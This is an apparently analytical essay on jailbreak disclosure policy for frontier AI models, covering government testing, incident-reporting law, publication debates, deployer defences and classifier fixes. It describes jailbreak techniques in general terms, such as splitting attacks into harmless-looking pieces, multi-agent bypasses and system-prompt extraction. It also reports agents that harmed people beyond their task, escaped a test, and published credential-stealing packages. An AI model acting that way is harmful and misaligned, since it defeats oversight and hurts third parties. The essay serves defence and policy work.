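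Hayum expects the process to give officials a reliable picture of the threat, but they would still have to decide how to respond and find the legal power to do so.

### What government testers already do

Companies submit their models to CAISI voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, and many other leading companies have since joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI and AISI have also worked with OpenAI to test its products, including its safeguards against biological misuse.

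Companies do act on some of the findings. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own announcement. The government tester and the provider worked well together, but the flaws were security vulnerabilities in a product, which are usually easier to fix than jailbreaks.

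Citing Anthropic's model card, CNAS reports that the British institute's staff found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours that worked in a single exchange, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS does not call the jailbreak universal. The arrangement was voluntary, so Anthropic could decide how to respond. It released the model and evidently did not regard the finding as a reason to wait.

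Government testers can also have accidents. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, having tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. AISI was open about the incident, and several companies had similar ones. But if someone had reported a serious cyber jailbreak in September, the British government might have had to assess it without its best testers.

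### The vulnerability clearinghouse

In the same executive order of 2 June, Trump told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirm that they are real, and help to distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks, although the clearinghouse's name could suggest a place to report them.

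The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle, and again described only software and cyber vulnerabilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helps the Treasury run it, and in August described it as a system for taking in, validating and removing duplicates from "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". "AI-enabled" here means that people use AI to find the flaws. The law firm Wiley reads the programme the same way in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). All the public evidence indicates that Gold Eagle takes software flaws, not jailbreaks, though a conventional security flaw in an AI product would presumably qualify.

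Confusion about whether Gold Eagle handles jailbreaks is understandable. It receives reports through VINCE, the system that CERT/CC already runs, and CERT/CC has coordinated a few jailbreaks. A researcher could therefore report a jailbreak through VINCE and have CERT/CC handle it, but this would be part of CERT/CC's older work, not Gold Eagle. Anthropic also promised to join the clearinghouse and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks in the same paragraph.

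The government could extend Gold Eagle to jailbreaks, but the programme may have trouble handling its current work. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts, and the outlet reported that without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months. By late August, according to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic alone had disclosed 2,300 flaws that its models had found in open-source software, and only 421 were known to have a patch. Jailbreak reports would add to the workload because analysts have to test them many times and sometimes need a weapons specialist.

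Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target", and that the Treasury lacks the relationships that CERT/CC and CISA have built with researchers over decades. Companies share flaws with Gold Eagle voluntarily, so its success depends on whether they trust it, as GovCIO Media notes in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Alex Stamos saw no need for the programme and wanted the administration to restaff CISA, which Congress had already given the job of warning people about flaws.

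Gold Eagle could still limit the harm from cyber jailbreaks. An attacker who gets a model to find flaws in a hospital's software gains less if the hospital has already patched them.

### Promises and unpublished arrangements

The voluntary framework that Trump called for in the same order deals with models' capabilities before release. Developers could ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model and show it to the government early. The order contains no procedure for jailbreaks reported after release.

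Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that month that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress had criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The unpublished arrangements may include a procedure for jailbreaks, but researchers cannot use it if they do not know about it. There is no public sign that CAISI and the NSA have set up the standing intake that CNAS proposed.

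Anthropic has published its own commitments to quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse it identifies and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently, and will show the government its reports on malicious users before publishing them. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will offer early access to those models and their safeguards, and its engineers will help the testers. It has also promised computing power for government research.

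These commitments would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing over a report they had not examined together. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, has not named an agency or set a deadline, and could withdraw the promise. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in the House on 27 August, would attach legal requirements to some of the government's agreements with AI companies. The bill's text was not yet public when *Policy Pulse* described it a few days later, so it was too early to say whether the requirements would cover jailbreaks.

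### What providers must report by law

The EU and California both require the largest developers to report certain incidents, and the table gives the deadlines for a first report. The European deadlines come from the *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Californian deadlines come from the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

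| Incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU: a death | 10 days | Same |
| EU: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
| California: "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
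| California: critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

The EU deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it reasonably suspects that the model was a cause. An indirect role is enough, so if a criminal used a jailbroken model to plan an attack that shut down a power station, the provider would have to report it.

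A researcher's jailbreak that has not led to harm, however, would not trigger any of the deadlines in the table. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their results, such as a death or serious damage to property. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The European Commission has since said that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, and gives stolen model weights and cyberattacks as examples. A researcher who gets a model to write attack code and reports it to the provider has not breached anybody's security in this sense.

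A jailbreak finding could still reach the AI Office more slowly, through an updated Model Report. The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons, found by an honest researcher, seems to fit. Signatories must also keep their safeguards "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking, and explain in a Model Report why they consider the model's risks acceptable. If a near miss seriously undermines that explanation, they must update the report and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the new version. But the company judges whether its explanation still holds, and it need only finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time". LawAI thinks the Commission should clarify whether the incident rules cover near misses, and argues that they should cover those that reveal a material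 increase in risk.

Companies may also read the existing duty narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. If a provider can leave out that incident, a jailbreak that has hurt nobody is even less likely to be reported. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so companies have had little guidance from actual cases. The Commission has tried to encourage reporting by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting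 under the EU AI Act*.

California's law excludes harmless jailbreaks more clearly. Counsel Stack gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

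A jailbreak would normally qualify only under the second kind. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a user who tricks a model. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not extend to other jailbreaks.

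The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic mainly defended Fable 5 by saying that other AI models could produce the same results. That would not meet this exception, but the public records of some of the flaws might.

Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. A researcher could use it to report a jailbreak, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. LawAI points out that the office has no authority to share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure, which would be necessary for a jailbreak that works on several models.

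The governor's order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend changes to this law. LawAI wants developers to report stolen weights and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not they cause harm. It also wants them to report near misses and other incidents they believe are material to public safety. This last category could include a serious jailbreak that nobody has misused.

In July 2026 Rep. Trahan's office published the text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act*. Its list of critical safety incidents resembles California's, but it counts stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that three of the four types of incident on the list require no harm. A jailbreak that a user carries out would probably still fall under the remaining type, which does require harm.

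### Haste and politics

The most common objection to a government role is how the US government used its power in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", because officials had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous and no formal testing process. The Brennan Center (2026) called it "chaotic". Supporters of the CNAS plan can answer that governments act hastily when they have no process. Staff already in place who know how to reproduce a jailbreak could advise a minister within days.

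A process would do less to prevent political decisions. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. The ruling did not concern the export controls, but it gives more reason to suspect that officials might use a jailbreak as a pretext. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become "a tool of political power". CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, so its officials could be pressured to give a convenient grade. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this risk.

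Legal limits could also help, but they are currently unclear. Just Security argues that the administration could not have created a compulsory licensing system by executive order, because such a system needs a basis in statute. The Harvard Law Review argues that the Commerce Department probably could not have listed the models themselves as controlled goods instead of treating access as an export, because the category for model weights depended on a Biden-era rule that the department had rescinded in May 2025. Officials who want to restrict a jailbroken model therefore have to stretch an old law or put informal pressure on the company, and both are hard to review. Anthropic has asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers.

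### Secret evidence

Officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. If they published exactly which answers would help someone build a weapon, they would give useful hints to people trying to build one. Their evidence that a foreign spy agency has a jailbreak may come from a source they need to protect.

But officials can keep the reasons for a grade secret and still give the provider the method. To train a classifier, Anthropic's engineers needed the prompts and outputs, which Amazon had and which were not obviously secret, rather than what American spies had learned about China. The executive order already allows officials to share their classified assessments of models with developers "as appropriate", and they could share assessments of jailbreaks in the same way. The government's refusal to publish the voluntary framework is harder to defend, since companies and researchers could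 follow a reporting procedure without learning anything about weapons.

### Defenders and foreign models

Restricting a model also takes a tool away from people who repair software. In his 2 June order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Ten days later, the controls on Fable 5 took one of those models away from them. When it came back, it had a stricter classifier, so defenders could do less with it than before.

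CNAS's graded responses would reduce the disruption to defenders. If officials limited a model to verified users, many defenders could keep working while the provider prepared a fix. The government did roughly this on 26 June, when it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. But a volunteer who maintains open-source software may need the help more than a large company does, and will generally find it harder to get approved.

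American officials also have little power over models from other countries. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. It cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released only to organisations the government had vetted. The concern is reasonable, because one of the models that reproduced Amazon's exploit demonstration in Anthropic's retests, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese and was unaffected by an order against Fable 5. Governments also cannot recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

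This weakens the case for restricting a model more than the case for assessing a jailbreak. If officials find that a freely available model gives the same answers, they know that a shutdown would achieve little and that they should warn the likely victims. European law reaches somewhat further because it covers foreign companies that sell their models in the EU, but it doesn't cover people who run a downloaded copy at home.

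## The view that findings should be published so that users can protect themselves

Supporters of open publication object when providers use non-disclosure agreements to keep jailbreaks secret and when governments classify their evidence. They say that secrecy protects companies from criticism, that attackers find the same methods anyway, and that organisations relying on a model need to know when its safeguards fail. These are good reasons to tell the public that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and whether it still works, but much weaker reasons to publish the working prompt.

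### The full-disclosure argument when there is no patch

The people who posted software flaws to Bugtraq expected publicity to force companies to fix them. They also thought the owner of an affected computer could protect it before a patch arrived, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that public scrutiny was the only reliable way to improve security.

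The self-protection argument mostly fails for jailbreaks, because the people at risk seldom control the model. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write an attack on a hospital. The hospital cannot switch off the chatbot, and its staff could not learn from the prompt which of their computers the criminal will attack. They can install updates, separate important systems from the rest of the network and keep backups. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), from the security company ZeroFox, gives roughly this advice, but a hospital should do all of it whether or not anyone has published a jailbreak.

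Deployers have more control. A bank whose customer chatbot runs on a vulnerable model can restrict the chatbot, add a filter or change supplier if someone tells it about the problem. Individual users can occasionally protect themselves too. Barton-Cooper adapted his universal jailbreak to make the model give harmful advice to a person who had asked an innocent question. Someone would have to insert the jailbreak text between the user and the model, perhaps in an unofficial app, and a user who knew of the danger could avoid such apps.

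Publicity can still push a provider to act, but Fable 5 is an awkward example for supporters of openness, because Anthropic built its new classifier after a private report and a government order.

Openness did help people judge that case afterwards. Willison (2026) first read about Katie Moussouris's explanation in The Atlantic. He then read her own account of what Amazon's researchers had done and called the episode absurd, because fixing bugs is a normal job for a coding model. Others drew a different conclusion from it. Without her account, readers would have had to choose between Anthropic's description of the finding and the government's.

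Outsiders usually have less to go on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. Its panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "little external input", among other weaknesses. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A customer can learn something about a company's procedures from such grades, but can't learn how often people defeat its safeguards unless somebody publishes findings.

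### Whether attackers already have the methods

Publishing a jailbreak does little extra harm if criminals already know it. There is some evidence that different people find the same methods. In September 2025 Barton-Cooper noticed that a prompt he had written for safety research could be turned into a universal jailbreak. He had it working reliably on one model within about three hours, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous researcher and probably the best-known jailbreaker, later published a jailbreak based on a similar idea that he had developed independently. A criminal could presumably have found the idea too.

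Experts also keep breaking models' safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Davies reported that his team had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested. His definition of a universal jailbreak was demanding, since it required accurate harmful help throughout a long process. His team had worked with most of the leading companies for two years. 0DIN, a bug bounty business that collects jailbreaks, tests each new model with those that have worked before. Around the time of the shutdown, it counted eleven that still worked on Fable 5. 0DIN benefits from demand for such tests, but attackers can also easily reuse old jailbreaks.

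Davies also found that breaking the models had become significantly harder. This weakens the argument for publishing everything, because full disclosure becomes more dangerous as safeguards improve, at least for the jailbreaks that are hardest to find. Many attackers can find a jailbreak without help if it takes a hobbyist an afternoon, but if it takes a skilled team several weeks, a published prompt could save an attacker most of that work.

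### Evidence that criminals use published jailbreaks

Criminals discuss jailbreaks. ZeroFox found a person on a criminal forum asking whether anybody had tested a jailbreak on the new Claude models. The person added that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through the messaging app Telegram. On 8 June 2026, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

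A Russian-speaking criminal went further on 10 June, claiming to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives its model. The poster shared a demonstration, the jailbreak file and explanatory notes with the forum. ZeroFox reported the claim without confirming it. Even if the instructions were genuine, bypassing them would not necessarily defeat the separate classifiers. The post shows that criminals share jailbreak methods with one another, so some methods would circulate even if researchers withheld their findings.

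Published prompts can also remain useful for a long time. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online over a year. Five of them worked about 95 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these five had been online for more than 240 days. Those models had weaker protection than today's leading ones. Still, anyone who searched during those eight months could have copied a working method, and OpenAI could have found it the same way.

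In the clearest case of serious misuse, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state jailbroke Claude. They used it against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them, dividing the attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny, credits him with predicting the technique 11 months before the disclosure. Anthropic detected the hackers in mid-September, so supporters of openness can fairly say that it had a public warning and about nine months to prepare. Opponents can answer that the hackers could have read the same warning. It is unclear whether they did, and professional spies would not have needed it to think of dividing a suspicious job into innocent-looking parts.

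The reports about Boko Haram are more alarming but harder to assess. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the group reportedly wants its members to use jailbroken models to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks, and some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. In both cases they are relaying other people's reports, and they do not say where either group got its methods.

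This evidence shows that dangerous people want working jailbreaks and sometimes use them. We can't learn much from it about how many of those jailbreaks came from researchers, or how much the models' answers helped. But a group that trains its members in jailbreaking would probably collect any prompt it could find, so it is reasonable to assume that somebody will misuse a powerful jailbreak once it is published.

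### What independent researchers publish

Pliny normally publishes his prompts and keeps a public collection of them. Latent Space describes BT6, a group of 28 hackers that he leads, as committed to "radical transparency". The group's members generally refuse work if they cannot release the resulting data. Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty partly for this reason. He also complained that the test website was faulty and that the rules changed during the contest.

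He regards model safeguards as "security theater" that makes models less capable without making anyone safer. His main reason is that freely available models soon match the protected ones, so an attacker who cannot jailbreak a leading model only has to wait. He would rather people worked on safety in the physical world. This is a serious objection to relying on safeguards alone, but a delay can still be useful. If a safeguard holds for six months, software companies have that time to repair the flaws that a stronger model could find.

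Another problem with publishing on social media is that the provider may dispute the finding, as happened with Pliny's claim about Fable 5 in June 2026. Soon after the model's release, he said he had bypassed its safeguards by using several AI agents together, and posted examples involving cyberattacks and chemistry. He later published what he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its main safeguards, and it did not confirm that the prompt was authentic, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

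An ordinary reader could not easily tell who was right. SecurityWeek explained that Fable 5 automatically passes requests in sensitive areas to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A screenshot of an alarming answer may therefore not show which model wrote it, and someone who knows chemistry would still have to check whether the answer was dangerous. Publication made the public aware of the dispute but gave them little help in deciding whether to stop using Fable 5.

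In July 2026 Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it, an exception for someone who had built his reputation on releasing prompts. Withholding it kept a potentially dangerous method from people who might have copied it, but the public had to take his claim on trust. A neutral expert could have tested the jailbreak privately and published the result, so that customers would know whether to worry without seeing the prompt.

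Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some researchers publish for attention, in retaliation against a company, or to force a quick fix, rather than on principle. They cite an independent researcher who recently released details of six Microsoft flaws, and treat the case as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them. On this view, a provider can prevent some reckless publication by treating researchers decently.

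### How academic authors handle disclosure

Academics have to publish to advance their careers, and other scientists need enough detail to check their results. For most of the well-known papers, researchers told providers before publishing, but they differed in how much they released.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described an automatic way to generate text that jailbreaks a model, and they released nearly everything, including the code. They developed the attacks on open models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots. According to their ethics statement, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. They thought full disclosure would add little harm because jailbreaks were already common and any dedicated team could discover the technique. They also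 expected the danger to grow as people gave models more power to act, and wanted others to understand the weakness before then.

Publishing jailbreak findings was reasonable in 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot could do much less than one can now. It would be harder to defend publishing an automatic attack on a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) followed a schedule closer to the one used for software vulnerabilities. They found that a simple request could make ChatGPT repeat private text from its training data, which is more a privacy flaw than a jailbreak. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later.

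Publishing full details is least risky when the attack no longer works, as with a more recent paper that Willison discusses. The paper describes how models in the same family shared an encryption key, which let an outsider take a model's encrypted hidden reasoning and get a weaker model in the family to reveal it. The researchers reported this to the providers, all of which acknowledged the report, and later found that their attacks no longer worked. A provider can change how it uses encryption keys much more easily than it can change what a model has learned, so readers of the paper could learn from the mistake without being able to repeat the attack.

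Barton-Cooper wrote up his universal jailbreak in two versions. The public one describes the prompt in general terms and gives test results. He put fuller details in a private report, which companies and government AI institutes can request. Starting in September 2025, he also reported the jailbreak to providers wherever he could find a way to.

His public results are useful even without the prompt. He tested 23 models from seven providers on 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked almost every time on several models whose weights anyone can download, and never on the newest Claude models he tried. A business choosing a supplier could learn a good deal from that difference, though a model that resists one jailbreak may not resist another. He used a Claude model to grade the answers, so a second grading model from another company would have made the comparison more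 convincing.

Barton-Cooper recognised that even this limited publication carries some risk. Attackers can use a list of the most vulnerable models to decide where to start, and a skilled reader might reconstruct the prompt from a general description. He decided that public awareness was worth the risk, partly because others had already documented every technique he combined.

Notifying providers is worthwhile even when a jailbreak uses only published techniques, which some authors may think providers should already know about. Every part of Barton-Cooper's jailbreak was public knowledge, yet the combination still worked on several leading models, so their providers had evidently not blocked it. Sending an email also takes an author very little effort.

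Conferences have different requirements. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has told authors that notifying the affected companies will nearly always help protect users. It considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication sufficient and expects longer delays only in exceptional cases. USENIX Security, another leading conference, began requiring every paper to discuss ethics in 2025.

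NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in a checklist what safeguards they have put on any data or models with a high risk of misuse, but the checklist does not set a notice period for jailbreaks. An author who moves from a security conference to a machine-learning one may therefore find that telling the provider is largely a matter of personal judgement.

### What deployers can do without waiting for the provider

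A deployer cannot retrain the provider's model, but it controls the product built around it. OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security standards, recommends in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) that deployers treat a model's output with as much suspicion as text typed by a stranger. If a model writes a database command, for example, the application should check the command before running it. A jailbreak may then produce a bad answer without also damaging the deployer's systems.

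OWASP also advises deployers to give a model only the tools and permissions it needs. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need to issue refunds. If it does handle refunds, the payment system should independently check that the customer is entitled to one, and staff should approve large amounts. These limits work even against jailbreaks that nobody has reported and are the main defence against prompt injection.

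Deployers can also add their own filters. A provider's classifier must allow many unusual questions because its users include chemists, novelists and programmers, but a shop that deploys the model can block anything unrelated to shopping. A clever user may still disguise a request, but the filter will stop a lot of casual misuse and annoy few real customers. A general assistant for a university would gain much less from this approach.

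Logging helps a deployer discover what the filters missed. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), published by the British cyber security centre, its American counterpart CISA and agencies from other countries, advises organisations to monitor and log what users send to a model so that they can investigate misuse. Because the logs will contain customers' private conversations, a deployer has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

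Testing needs many attempts, because a jailbreak that fails once may succeed later. If a bank runs a known jailbreak 300 times and gets 300 refusals, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, assuming that the attempts are independent. That may be good enough if the jailbreak only produces rude language, but it is little assurance if one success would let a customer transfer someone else's money. The bank should also repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, since an update can bring back an old weakness.

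The deployer then needs someone to receive findings. Customers and call-centre staff will often see a strange answer before the security team does, and they need to know whom to tell. Whoever receives the report should record the model version and the time, try to reproduce the answer, restrict the feature if necessary and inform the provider. The joint guidelines also recommend keeping channels open for security feedback from inside and outside an organisation, and permitting researchers to look for flaws. SANS, a security training organisation, points to government guidance from 15 July 2026 for software makers and online services that want to set up a disclosure programme, which could help a deployer that has never run one.

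Finally, deployers need a plan for losing access to the model. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends deciding in advance when to switch a system off and how to tell the people who depend on it. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had only hours' notice on 12 June. A deployer that had tested a second model could have kept working that weekend, although it would also have had to check the replacement's safeguards.

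These defences protect a deployer's own service and customers, but they do not stop a stranger from asking a public chatbot, or a model downloaded and run at home, for help with a weapon. A deployer such as a bank or shop never sees that conversation and so cannot block it. When a jailbreak is useful mainly for that purpose, publishing the prompt would help attackers far more than it would help people trying to protect themselves.

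## Whether a jailbreak can be fixed, and what the fix costs

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw. If nobody can fix jailbreaks, giving providers a deadline makes little sense, and an embargo that waits for a fix will never end. Evidence from 2026 suggests that providers can usually block a particular jailbreak within weeks, but skilled testers often find another soon after. Stricter safeguards can also block many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

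### What providers change and how long it takes

The usual fix is a new or retrained classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two-stage cyber classifiers. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally, and flags whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations more closely, and Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block. To train the classifiers, the company collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from its own automated attackers. Examples from an outside report could go into the same collection.

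Computing power is no longer the main expense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-stage system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system needs 3.5 per cent of the extra computing that the company's previous system required, largely because the probe uses almost no extra computing and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

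Retraining a classifier takes weeks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company revised one that was blocking too much. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to block and allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The work took "several weeks". The classifier for Amazon's technique took at most 18 days, from the export order on 12 June to Anthropic's announcement on 30 June. That is well within the 45 days that CERT/CC normally gives a software company.

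A provider can also retrain the model itself to refuse more often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model from July. OpenAI published these figures on 1 September, before releasing Astra. Anyone who needed that improvement as a fix for GPT-5.6 would have waited at least seven weeks and then had to switch models.

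Acting against accounts can be quicker than fixing a jailbreak, but it leaves the weakness in place for others who have learned the same jailbreak. OpenAI can monitor a suspicious account more closely, limit what it can do, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban it. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool", because honest security work can look like an attack. It probably works best against people who need many attempts.

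Withdrawing a model is the surest way to stop a jailbreak within hours. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, but this also stopped all harmless uses of the model.

A provider that needs to act quickly can block too much at first and narrow the block later. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are. But its draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks with "no near-term mitigation", which Anthropic says exploit a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

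### How well the fixes hold

Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for the Fable 5 fix covers the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the fix works against reworded versions. But CAISI also tested the new safeguards, so the public does not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's word.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model succeeded on 83.6 per cent of the tasks without the jailbreak, and on almost as many, 83.0 per cent, with the jailbreak and blocking switched off. This second rate fell to 10.0 per cent with the safeguards OpenAI had at that stage, and to zero after further work.

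Four private testing organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. AISI, however, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, even though OpenAI used its reports to improve the system between rounds. Some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long agentic tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

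Unlike a criminal, AISI's staff could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer. Even so, if OpenAI's repairs had removed the underlying weakness, AISI should have had more trouble in the later rounds.

A duty to fix is therefore workable if it covers the reported technique and close variations of it. To show that it had complied, a provider could let the finder or a government tester run the attack again. It could not honestly promise that no similar jailbreak remained, so an embargo that depended on such a promise would keep the finding secret permanently. The provider also has to keep checking. OpenAI says it retests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which should catch an old weakness that returns.

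### The January 2026 and GPT-5.5 tests

People who think safeguards can hold often cite Anthropic's January 2026 result, and people who doubt it cite AISI's success against GPT-5.5 three months later. The two tests had very different designs.

| | Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Red-teamers, under the rules of Anthropic's bounty programme | AISI's experts |
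| Subject | Eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied |
| Standard for success | Answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model | Prohibited content for every request, including in agentic tasks |
| Effort | About 1,736 hours in total, over some 198,000 attempts | Six hours to develop the successful attack |
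| Result | No technique met the standard | One universal jailbreak |

The hours measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total time all the testers spent, including those who failed, whereas AISI's six hours is how long experts took to succeed. Cyber requests are also probably harder to police than questions about nerve agents, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

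Anthropic's result also depends on a strict definition of "universal". One technique, found after 30 hours, drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues classed it as a high-risk vulnerability but not as universal. Yet in a footnote they define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the questions in a field. The technique would seem to meet that definition if it worked consistently.

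According to another footnote, bounty participants had also failed to find a universal jailbreak in the previous version of the system. Experts outside the bounty then found several, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty shows that the participants did not break the system with the methods they used. It is much weaker evidence that a government laboratory or a well-funded criminal group would also fail.

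The newest version may not have been stronger than the one before. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the earlier version and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between one and two.

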